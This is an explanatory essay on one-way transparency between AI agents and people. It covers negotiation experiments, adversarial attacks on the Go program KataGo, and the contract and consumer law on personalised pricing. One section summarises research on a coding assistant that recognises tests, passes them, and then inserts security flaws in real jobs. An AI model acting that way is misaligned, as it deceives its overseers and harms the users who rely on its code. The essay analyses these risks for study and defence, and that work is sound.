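Stronger agents in these experiments seem to benefit more from bargaining well than from reading their opponents. In Project Deal, one Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. An agent can ask for more, wait longer or check its arithmetic without knowing anything particular about its opponent. But a stronger model might also choose a better opening price because it has a better idea of what buyers will pay, and the prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

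Very few experiments isolate how much an agent gains from reading its opponent. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that agents negotiate better when they estimate their opponent's limit before each message, but in the same step they also guess the opponent's tactics and plan their own strategy. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies the information each agent receives while keeping the roles and rules fixed, but that information is about the situation and doesn't include access to another agent's code.

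In most studies where agents can read an opponent's code, both sides can do so. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe their work as the first on how language models behave in games of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their players were simple programs and did not negotiate a price.

None of these studies tests bargaining in which one language model can read the other's instructions or code beforehand while keeping its own hidden. That access could reveal more than the opponent's limit. For example, a seller that could see a buyer's full instructions might learn that the buyer will accept any price within its budget after five rounds, and it could run a copy of the buyer to check.

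A direct test would pair strong and weak models in every combination and let neither, one or both models read the other. If the strong model's advantage stayed the same without this access, it would come from better bargaining. If the advantage grew mainly when the strong model could read the weak one, reading would be contributing to it. The test should also include a weak model that can read a strong one, since only that case would show whether access can make up for lower capability.

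## Who can read whom between people and frontier AI?

People and frontier AI models can read each other to some extent, but by different means. A company that develops a model can copy it, run the copies in invented situations and inspect the activity inside the network. A model can do none of this to a person and can only predict people statistically. Current models are poor at telling one individual from another.

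Because a developer can copy a model, it can repeat an interaction with it as many times as it likes. For example, it can run the same negotiation 1,000 times, changing one word each time, and no copy will remember the earlier runs. A seller couldn't test 1,000 opening prices on the same human customer, because the customer would leave long before the end.

The table shows the access each party usually has.

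| Party | Access to a frontier model | Access to people |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can copy it, rerun it and inspect its internals | Records of how customers use its products |
| Ordinary user | Can send it messages, or run a copy if the weights are public | What they know about the people they deal with |
| Weaker AI agent | Sees only the messages they exchange | The conversation and any records its owner supplies |
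| Another frontier model | Sees only the messages they exchange, unless someone gives it more | The same, plus general patterns learned in training |

A user's access depends on how the developer releases the model. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that publishing the weights gives users the model itself, but they then need computing power and expertise to use it. Users who reach a model through the developer's servers avoid those requirements but have little control over updates, so the model they use today may differ from the one they tested last month.

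### Why is running a copy not enough?

A developer that tests a copy of a model learns how it behaves in the situations the developer thought to try. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that such tests may reveal little about a system that adapts its behaviour to them. The system doesn't have to be conscious or even very clever. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. AI models may also act differently when they recognise a test.

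In the paper's main example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests. If the company finds no deliberate security flaw, it uses the assistant for 10,000 real jobs. The assistant is equally likely to be aligned and always write secure code, or to be misaligned and have the goal of inserting flaws in real jobs. What the company learns from a perfect test record depends on how a misaligned assistant would behave.

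| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned | Flaws in 10,000 jobs if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws 1% of the time, regardless of the situation | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from real jobs, and chooses the best rate for its aims | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Sees an unmistakable sign of reality in 1% of real jobs | 100% | 50% | 100 |

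In the second row, the assistant weighs the gain from each flaw against the risk of failing a test, as Bob's robot did when Alice ran it several times. Its best rate is one flaw in 1,001 jobs. Testing helps a lot here because it catches most misaligned assistants and forces the rest to behave well nearly all the time.

The last row applies the researchers' reasoning to a sign that no test can contain, such as a payment that really goes through. The assistant writes secure code until it sees such a sign, so even a million tests would not catch it. Waiting is its best plan if the sign appears in more than about one in 1,000 real jobs. If instead some tests contain signs that they are tests, the absence of a sign suggests a real job. The assistant may then risk inserting a flaw, and further tests can catch it.

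The tester must also be able to recognise a flaw. A misaligned assistant could limit itself to inserting flaws that look like honest mistakes or that nobody notices.

Kovařík and colleagues argue that looking inside the model may not avoid these problems, because this method also relies on observed examples. A model could also learn to make its internals less informative, although this may be harder than passing an ordinary test. They leave open whether more capable AI will help developers build realistic tests more than it helps models see through them. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they warn against treating the numbers as predictions about real systems.

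### How weak programs beat a superhuman Go player

Access can outweigh a very large difference in capability. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) defeated it with programs that lose to human amateurs.

The attacking programs had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning they could query its neural network for the move it would play in any position but could not see its weights. A Go program normally looks ahead by using its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which in effect assumes that the opponent plays as it does. The attackers instead predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network. They also trained against fixed copies of KataGo, so they learned to beat it without learning to play Go well.

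One attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Once KataGo had a rule against passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against this defended version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3 percent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which would take a good home computer more than an hour, KataGo still lost 72 percent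 of 50 games.

The attacker's predictions were not very accurate, since it assumed that KataGo would move without looking ahead, but they had to be about the right opponent. When the attacker played two other superhuman programs while still predicting KataGo's moves, it won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team beat Leela Zero with the same trick, so it had the same weakness as KataGo.

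The expert had learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, and he played without computer help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game he played in an ordinary way, avoiding fights and securing territory.

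### Could KataGo's defenders fix the weakness?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that occur in the ring attack. The existing attacker soon won almost no games, but after more training it won 47 percent of them when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had received much more of the same training. It also tested two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of its weakness. The table shows how attackers did against each defended program when that program examined 65,536 positions per move.

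| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on positions from earlier attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still used versions of the ring trick. Human players can easily see what the versions have in common, but the defended programs had learned to stop particular attacks without learning the general idea.

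The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Examining more positions also helped KataGo's December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this research by the organisation FAR.AI, reports that an attacker's win rate against that network fell from 65 percent at 4,096 positions to 27 percent at 65,536.

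A network that combines the two designs may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a network cut an attacking program's success rate from about 70 percent to 24 percent. But the network may still fail against new attackers, as Tseng and colleagues' defences did after working well against existing ones.

KataGo's training site announced in August 2026 that the main project was switching to transformer networks, which are stronger than its earlier ones. Stronger networks are not necessarily more resistant to attack, as the vision transformer's results show.

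The conditions in these experiments were nearly ideal for the reader. In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so being read could not help KataGo. Each version of KataGo was also fixed, so the attackers could practise against it for as long as they liked while it learned nothing about them. A weaker agent that could query a stronger one before a negotiation might find similar weaknesses, but a stronger agent could do the same to a weaker one more easily.

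### How people play against AI

People change their strategies when they know their opponent is an AI, even if the AI has no special access to them. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a guessing game in which the target is a fraction of the average guess. They chose 0, the equilibrium, more often against language models than against other people, and those who were good at strategic reasoning were especially likely to do so. Of 11 people who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

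If the models actually pick higher numbers, choosing 0 can lose, just as reasoning too many steps ahead can against people.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied 234 people playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, some against GPT-5.2 and others against another person. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another.

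Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. A chat before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People who could chat every round cooperated with the AI at least as much as others did with a human partner.

Their strategies differed, however. The most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Forty percent of players facing a person used it, and none of those facing the AI did. The most common strategy against the AI was to always cooperate, which 40 percent of players did, compared with 15 percent of those facing a person. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look the same as long as nobody defects.

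Unconditional cooperation did little harm in this experiment, because GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first. The strategy would be risky against an agent that wanted only points and could recognise it. A game lasts five rounds on average, so such an agent could expect 150 points from cooperating throughout. If it always defected, it could expect 185 points against an unconditional cooperator, but only 105 against tit-for-tat.

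### Fixing terms in advance

A weaker party that expects to be read can sometimes gain by committing to its terms first, as a Stackelberg leader does. Suppose the dealer would sell the car for $7,000 and can see that the buyer's agent cannot pay more than $7,500. The dealer can then make $500 or lose the sale.

The limit has to be binding, since a dealer who knows that the buyer can raise it with a text message will hold out until the buyer does. People also often fail to carry out their threats. Anwar and Georgalos found that participants followed through on threats to punish defection only about half the time. A player with an even chance of facing tit-for-tat or a partner who never punished would earn 145 points on average by always defecting, only slightly less than by cooperating.

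The dealer may also refuse in order to protect its prices on later sales. If other buyers who would pay $8,900 hear that the dealer accepted $7,500, they may send agents with the same limit, and each would cost the dealer $1,400. Refusing the first agent costs only $500. A large company that negotiates with thousands of customers is therefore in a better position to hold out than any one of them.

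Two parties can also take turns limiting themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a process like nuclear disarmament, in which each side gives up some options and the other checks this before giving up some of its own. Software may make this easier, because programmers can add code that rules out particular actions and lock it in. The process can't always reach a good outcome, and nobody knows a quick way to tell in every case whether it can.

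### Revealing less

Hiding information helps most when the two sides' interests conflict, as they do over a price. A buyer can leave her true limit out of her agent's instructions, so the agent cannot disclose it. She can also limit how many questions the seller can ask the agent, because repeated access can expose weaknesses. Attackers found one in the Go program KataGo by querying it and practising against it, without seeing its weights.

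Keeping an agent secret protects it less if similar agents are public. Wang and colleagues note that people have beaten FineArt, a Go program whose code is secret, using the ring attack, which came from work on the public program KataGo. An agent built on a popular model may likewise have weaknesses that someone has already found in a similar agent. Changing the agent regularly would help, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

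Hiding everything would also remove the benefits of being read. Alice invests with Bobble only because she can check that its assistant won't steal from her. A weaker party should therefore try to show that it will keep its side of a deal while concealing the worst deal it would accept.

### Using an equally strong agent

A stronger agent can protect its owner from bad deals. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice. Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate for their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposals for people who can't afford the best agents, which are to give everyone a basic level of service and to issue credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. It says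 an easy solution is unlikely, but that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

Matching agents by capability would be difficult because an agent's quality has several aspects. Sharp and colleagues list intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition, among others. Two agents with the same overall rating could still be badly matched in a negotiation. The number of agents also matters. A company could have 1,000 copies of a model rehearse a negotiation that its customer's single copy will enter unprepared. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, but the benefit of using several shrinks if they are alike.

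Having equally capable agents doesn't give two people equal access to each other's agents. If a buyer and a seller both hire the same public model, the seller can practise against its own copy of the model, leaving only the buyer's instructions and data unknown. The buyer can practise too, but a company that makes the same kind of sale every day has more reason to pay for it. KataGo shows that superior ability may do little to help an agent whose opponent has practised against it.

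### Demanding reciprocal disclosure

If one side insists on reading the other's agent, the other can ask for the same access in return. Theory strongly supports doing so in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where programs that can read each other can cooperate, but an agent should defect if its opponent can read it and it can't read its opponent. Mutual access may also help in haggling. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues told both agents each other's limits, the agents split the gains fairly evenly.

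However, a weaker party may not be able to use what a stronger one discloses. The weights of a frontier model are of little use to someone who can't afford to run it, and even its developer can't be sure what it will do outside a test. The stronger party might also disclose one program and run another.

The weaker party could therefore ask for something smaller and easier to check, such as a short program that sets the price. If the stronger party agreed, the weaker party could run the program on any case it chose. The parties would still need to confirm that this program sets the real price, for example by having someone they both trust run it.

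## What does the law forbid the stronger party to do?

A buyer who can't hide the most she would pay or hire an equally good agent may have to rely on the law. Suppose an online dealer sells a certain used car to most people for $7,500. Its model correctly predicts that one buyer will pay up to $9,000. She is a competent adult in no special difficulty. The dealer offers her the car for $8,950 without lying to her, and she accepts. Under ordinary contract law the sale is valid, but some newer laws would require the dealer to disclose that it used her personal data to set the price, or forbid it to do so.

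### Profiting from better information

The classic case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1817. In February 1815, Hector Organ, a New Orleans merchant, learned that Britain and the United States had made peace. Before the news became public, he bought 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm. A partner in the firm asked him whether there was any news that might raise the price, but there was no evidence that Organ gave a false answer. When the news came out, the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 percent, and the firm took the barrels back.

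Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ was "not bound to communicate" what he knew. Marshall thought a duty of disclosure would be hard to limit when both sides have equal means of finding things out. But neither side may "say or do any thing tending to impose upon the other". The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had deceived the firm.

American law now has several exceptions to this default. A party may not lie, tell a misleading half-truth or actively hide a defect, and must correct an earlier statement that has stopped being true. People in a relationship of trust, such as a lawyer and a client, must disclose more to each other. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of the law, a party must also correct the other's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract if staying silent would breach good faith and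 reasonable standards of fair dealing. Statutes require further disclosure in particular sales, such as those of houses and company shares.

None of these exceptions clearly covers the car buyer. She knows her own limit but doesn't know that the dealer has discovered it. Even French law, which has a general duty to share decisive information before a contract, excludes each party's estimate of what the thing is worth.

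Anthony Kronman gave an economic reason for the default in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). People would stop spending time or money on finding things out if they had to give the results away. This is a better defense of someone who studies the tobacco market than of the dealer. Growers and shippers learned from news of peace that tobacco had become more valuable, whereas knowing one buyer's limit mostly moves money from her to the dealer.

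### Taking advantage of a weakness

Courts sometimes set aside a contract because one party exploited the other's weakness. The leading Australian case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). Giovanni and Cesira Amadio, who were in their seventies and read little English, signed a guarantee for the debts of their son's building company. They thought it was limited to $50,000 and six months, but it had no limit. The bank knew the company was in serious trouble, and the couple did not. When the company collapsed, the bank demanded almost $240,000 from them. The High Court set the guarantee aside.

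In Canada, *Uber v Heller* (2020) concerned David Heller, a food delivery driver in Toronto who earned $400 to $600 a week. Uber's standard contract required him to take any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands, which would have cost him US$14,500 in initial fees. The Supreme Court refused to enforce this term.

Section 138(2) of the German Civil Code makes a contract void if someone exploits another person's weakness to obtain something clearly out of proportion to what they give in return. The table compares the tests.

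| | Weaker party's position | Terms of the deal | Stronger party's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A special disability that leaves no reasonable equality between the parties | The stronger party must show that the deal was fair, just and reasonable | The stronger party knew of the disability or deliberately ignored it |
| Canada | Unable to protect their interests adequately when making the contract | Improvident, meaning unduly good for the stronger party or unduly bad for the weaker one | Not required |
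| Germany | A predicament, inexperience, lack of judgment or considerable weakness of will | Clearly disproportionate | The stronger party knew of the weakness and used it |

In Australia, the weaker party's disability has to affect their ability to judge their own interests, and a difference in bargaining power alone is not enough. The High Court applied this rule strictly in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013). Harry Kakavas, a compulsive gambler, lost $20.5 million at a casino that had courted him with free flights and rebates. The court rejected his claim because he could still make rational decisions about whether to gamble and had negotiated his own terms. It also found that the casino had not knowingly victimised him. Australia's consumer statute separately bans unconscionable conduct in business, and in 2021 a federal appeal court held that this ban can apply even if the customer has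 no special disability.

The Canadian judges gave two common examples of a party who can't protect their own interests. One is a person who depends so heavily on the other side that refusing the deal would have serious consequences. The other is a person who can't understand terms that the other side understands well. The second resembles one-way transparency, but it concerns understanding the contract, and the car buyer understands that she is paying $8,950 for a car.

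German courts often treat a price of about twice the market value as especially disproportionate. Under the general rule in section 138(1), they may then presume that the stronger party acted reprehensibly. The buyer is paying about 19 percent more than the usual price, well below that level.

### When programs make the contract

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a dispute between two companies over trades that their programs had made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it. On 19 April 2017, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, some 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

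It happened in stages:

1. Quoine itself made about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making trades, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April, it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which lost access to outside prices. The exchange's list of open orders became very thin.
2. Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software calculated from the abnormal orders that their collateral was too low, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
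3. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the program would still have a number to work from if the list was empty. The customers' orders met offers at 10 bitcoin or just below.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was that a unilateral mistake made the trades void. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that, under Singapore law, a unilateral mistake occurs when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. But the programs that set the price had no beliefs that could be mistaken.

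The court therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so his choices had settled its responses in advance. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the trades would have been open to challenge if he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program, but the Court of Appeal also considered anything he learned up to the time of the trades.

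Boonen had no such knowledge. Asia Law Network explains that the customers' mistake also didn't qualify, because it was about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine's terms also described a completed order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a website statement that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found that nothing in the contract gave it a right to cancel the trades on its own. Quoine was liable to B2C2 for breach of contract.

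Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have let the trades be undone. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of them, and that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test seems closer to how people would judge a human trader who spotted the price. The majority's approach is more predictable for businesses that leave their programs running overnight, but it protects a programmer who never considered who might accept a strange offer.

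B2C2 did not read any other party. Quoine's pricing program was secret, and Boonen chose his fallback price without knowing that the program would fail. A car dealer whose model predicts the most a buyer will pay is using its advantage much more deliberately. Yet the *Quoine* test would not help the buyer, because she has made no mistake about the car or its price, and she might accept the same offer if she were fully informed.

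A language model would also raise a problem that the court did not have to solve, because its answers can vary and it may quote a price that no programmer chose or foresaw. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the rules on mistake might apply to such systems. A court could look at what the company knew when it decided to use the model, or at what its staff would have thought on seeing the deal, which would bring the law closer to Mance's view.

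### European rules on unfair practices and AI

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) forbids businesses from using unfair practices on consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made.

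EU law treats the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a person can still have cognitive biases. A court judges a practice by its effect on an average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably foresee this. The group must be clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity".

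The directive also bans aggressive practices, including using power over a consumer to apply pressure. But the European Commission said in guidance from 2021 that traders may set their own prices as long as they properly inform consumers about them.

The EU's AI Act has banned two relevant uses of AI since February 2025:

- Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
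- Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", such as extreme poverty, and so materially distort a person's behaviour.

In both cases, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company doesn't have to intend it, because the bans cover a system's effect as well as its objective. A chatbot that imitates a customer's grandson to get her savings could break the ban on manipulation. A system that finds people in extreme poverty and steers them into ruinous loans could break the ban on exploiting vulnerability. The act's introductory text says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

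### Rules on personalised prices

The newest rules apply even if the buyer can look after herself. Since 2022, a trader selling online to a consumer in the EU has had to say if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in effect since November 2025, similarly requires a business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The penalty can reach $1,000 for each violation. Insurers and many financial firms are exempt, as are ride-hailing fares that use location only to work out distance and time.

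Other American laws go beyond disclosure. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban companies from setting prices using data traceable to a person or their device, such as income, browsing history or current location. It would still allow loyalty discounts and reductions for groups such as teachers and older people (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature to become law. Maryland and Connecticut had already passed narrower bans, according to a consumer advocate Godoy interviewed.

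New Jersey followed in July, when its governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing that also stopped shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports. The law covers groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026), and applies to personal data that shops gather online or with cameras and sensors. CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* described a last attempt in August to pass a similar bill in California.

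On 12 November 2026, New York's city council approved a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods or services. New York was the second city to do so (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that companies including Uber had opposed the ban.

The day before, the European Commission had proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the regulation would carry over the directive's substance. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and that it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

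Article 13 of the proposal would ban personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The threshold for harm is lower than in the AI Act, which requires significant harm, but the ban would protect fewer people. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. For the most widespread infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

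### Which rules reach the dealer?

The table applies these rules to the sale at $8,950, supposing in each case that the sale falls under the law in question.

| Rule | Does it reach the sale? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Laidlaw v. Organ* | No | The dealer said nothing misleading |
| *Amadio* (Australia) | No | The buyer has no special disability |
| *Uber v Heller* (Canada) | Probably not | She can refuse, and the price is not extreme |
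| Section 138(2) (Germany) | No | She has none of the listed weaknesses |
| *Quoine* (Singapore) | No | She is not mistaken about any term |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably not | A high price doesn't by itself impair an informed decision |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Predicting her limit does not manipulate her |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No | She has no listed vulnerability |
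| EU and New York disclosure rules | Yes | The dealer must tell her that it personalised the price |
| One Fair Price Act, if signed | Yes | The dealer could not use her data to set the price |
| New York City's ban | Yes | Other customers pay less for the same car |
| New Jersey's ban | No | A car is not a grocery |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 13, if adopted | No | She is neither a minor nor vulnerable |

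Other rules would apply if the facts were slightly different. If the dealer's chatbot invented a rival buyer, that would be a misrepresentation. If the buyer had just lost her husband and could barely follow the conversation, and the dealer knew this, an Australian court might set the sale aside. If she needed a car that day to get a sick child to hospital and paid $18,000, she would have a good case in Germany and perhaps in Canada.

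The rules that do apply to the original sale concern the dealer's access to personal data. An experienced salesman who guessed the same limit from the buyer's shoes and tone of voice could charge her the same price without breaking those rules. The older doctrines mainly concern the weaker party's condition and the fairness of the terms, and none limits how well one party may predict another.

A disclosure rule makes the dealer tell the buyer that it can predict her, and the same knowledge helped the human in the number game. Once she reads the notice, she might look for another dealer, use a browser that reveals less about her, or send an agent who can't pay more than $7,500. But New York's notice doesn't show whether she is paying more or less than others, and she may stop reading it after seeing it on hundreds of products. A ban protects her even if she notices nothing, which matters because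 people may not realise they got a worse deal, as seemed to happen in Anthropic's Project Deal.

### Is everyone vulnerable online?

In *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Natali Helberger and colleagues argued that consumer law has the wrong idea of vulnerability, and that digital vulnerability is a general condition. An online seller can watch customers, run experiments on them and adjust what each one sees, so anyone may become vulnerable at some point, however well educated or careful. Helberger and her colleagues want the law to treat the imbalance itself as the problem and require traders to show that their practices are fair.

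*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also argues that online vulnerability depends on the situation. Money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can infer these states from behaviour. The Digital Fairness Act would replace "mental or physical infirmity" in the vulnerability test with disability, and would add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A bereavement might qualify, but ordinary tiredness after work probably would not, even if a seller had learned from its model that tired people pay more.

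BEUC says in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that digitalisation widens the gaps in information and bargaining power between businesses and consumers. It estimates the harm to consumers from unfair digital practices at no less than €7.9 billion a year, and wants the EU to update the core concepts of its consumer law.

There are good arguments against treating everyone as vulnerable. The word would no longer help a court identify people who need more protection than most, such as children or someone with dementia. A company also needs to know in advance what it may do, and it can't easily design a website around every visitor's passing moods. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, treats vulnerable consumers as a distinct group who need special attention. Business associations complained in a joint letter to the Commission,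 DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that the planned law contradicted the EU's promises of simpler rules and greater competitiveness.

Protecting vulnerable customers can also conflict with privacy. To deliberately avoid exploiting lonely or distressed customers, a seller has to find out who they are, which would mean collecting more sensitive data about everybody. The proposed Digital Fairness Act avoids this by not requiring sellers to find out, but a seller that doesn't will seldom know "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is vulnerable.

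The car buyer pays more because the dealer can read her and she can't read the dealer. Nothing is wrong with her judgment, so calling her vulnerable explains little. A rule about this kind of pricing, like New York's, could avoid part of this dispute because a court wouldn't have to decide whether she is vulnerable. But it would do nothing about manipulation that doesn't involve prices, so it could not replace protection for vulnerable people.

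### When does an accurate price do harm?

Charging each customer the most they will pay is not always bad for customers. Suppose the dealer can buy cars for $7,000 each and has 100 possible buyers, of whom 15 would pay up to $9,000, 65 up to $7,500 and 20 up to $7,200. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $7,500.

| | Everyone pays $7,500 | Each buyer pays their limit |
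|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 80 | 100 |
| Dealer's profit | $40,000 | $66,500 |
| Buyers' total gain | $22,500 | $0 |

Accurate prediction lets 20 more people buy a car, and they are likely to be poorer than the other buyers. It also raises the combined gain of the dealer and the buyers from $62,500 to $66,500, but the dealer takes the whole $66,500. Buyers would keep some of it if the dealer had to leave each of them a little to make sure of the sale, or faced competitors who could predict equally well.

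The dealer could get around a law that allowed personal discounts but no personal surcharges. Such a law would let the dealer charge the 20 poorest buyers $7,200 and everyone else $7,500, but the dealer could also raise its official price to $9,000 and offer "discounts" to 85 of the 100 buyers, which would bring back the prices in the right-hand column. The One Fair Price Act's exceptions for loyalty programmes and broad groups carry a milder form of this risk.

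*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, by Oren Bar-Gill, Cass Sunstein and Inbal Talgam-Cohen (2023), distinguishes between well-informed, rational consumers and those who lack information or have behavioural biases. When a company uses an algorithm to predict what the first group will pay, it may take more of their gains, but it can also expand the market. A company that uses an algorithm to find people in the second group can profit from their errors, which is much harder to defend. Bar-Gill and his colleagues favour making companies' algorithms more transparent to regulators and the public.

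Suppose the car buyer will pay $9,000 only because she greatly overestimates how long the car will last, and the car is really worth $7,200 to her. At the usual price, her mistake would cost her $300. If the dealer correctly predicts what she would pay and charges her $8,950, her mistake costs her $1,750, almost six times as much.

The *Restatement* might require the dealer to correct her mistake if the dealer knows about it. But the dealer's model may produce only a number. The model may have learned that people who visit certain pages pay more, without anybody at the dealership knowing that those people tend to be misinformed. A dealer could then benefit from deliberately staying ignorant. The Australian and German doctrines require proof that the dealer knew of a weakness, which would be very difficult to provide if it had never asked why the model chose some customers.

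Current models are poor at identifying one person's limit, so few sellers can yet do this as precisely as the example supposes. But a seller with many customers can profit from mistakes without much precision. The AI Act would not excuse the seller for lacking harmful intent. It would be harder to show that the system used a manipulative technique or exploited a listed vulnerability, and that losing $1,750 on a car is significant harm. The act's introductory text mentions harms that accumulate over time, which might help a buyer whom many sellers overcharge in the same way.
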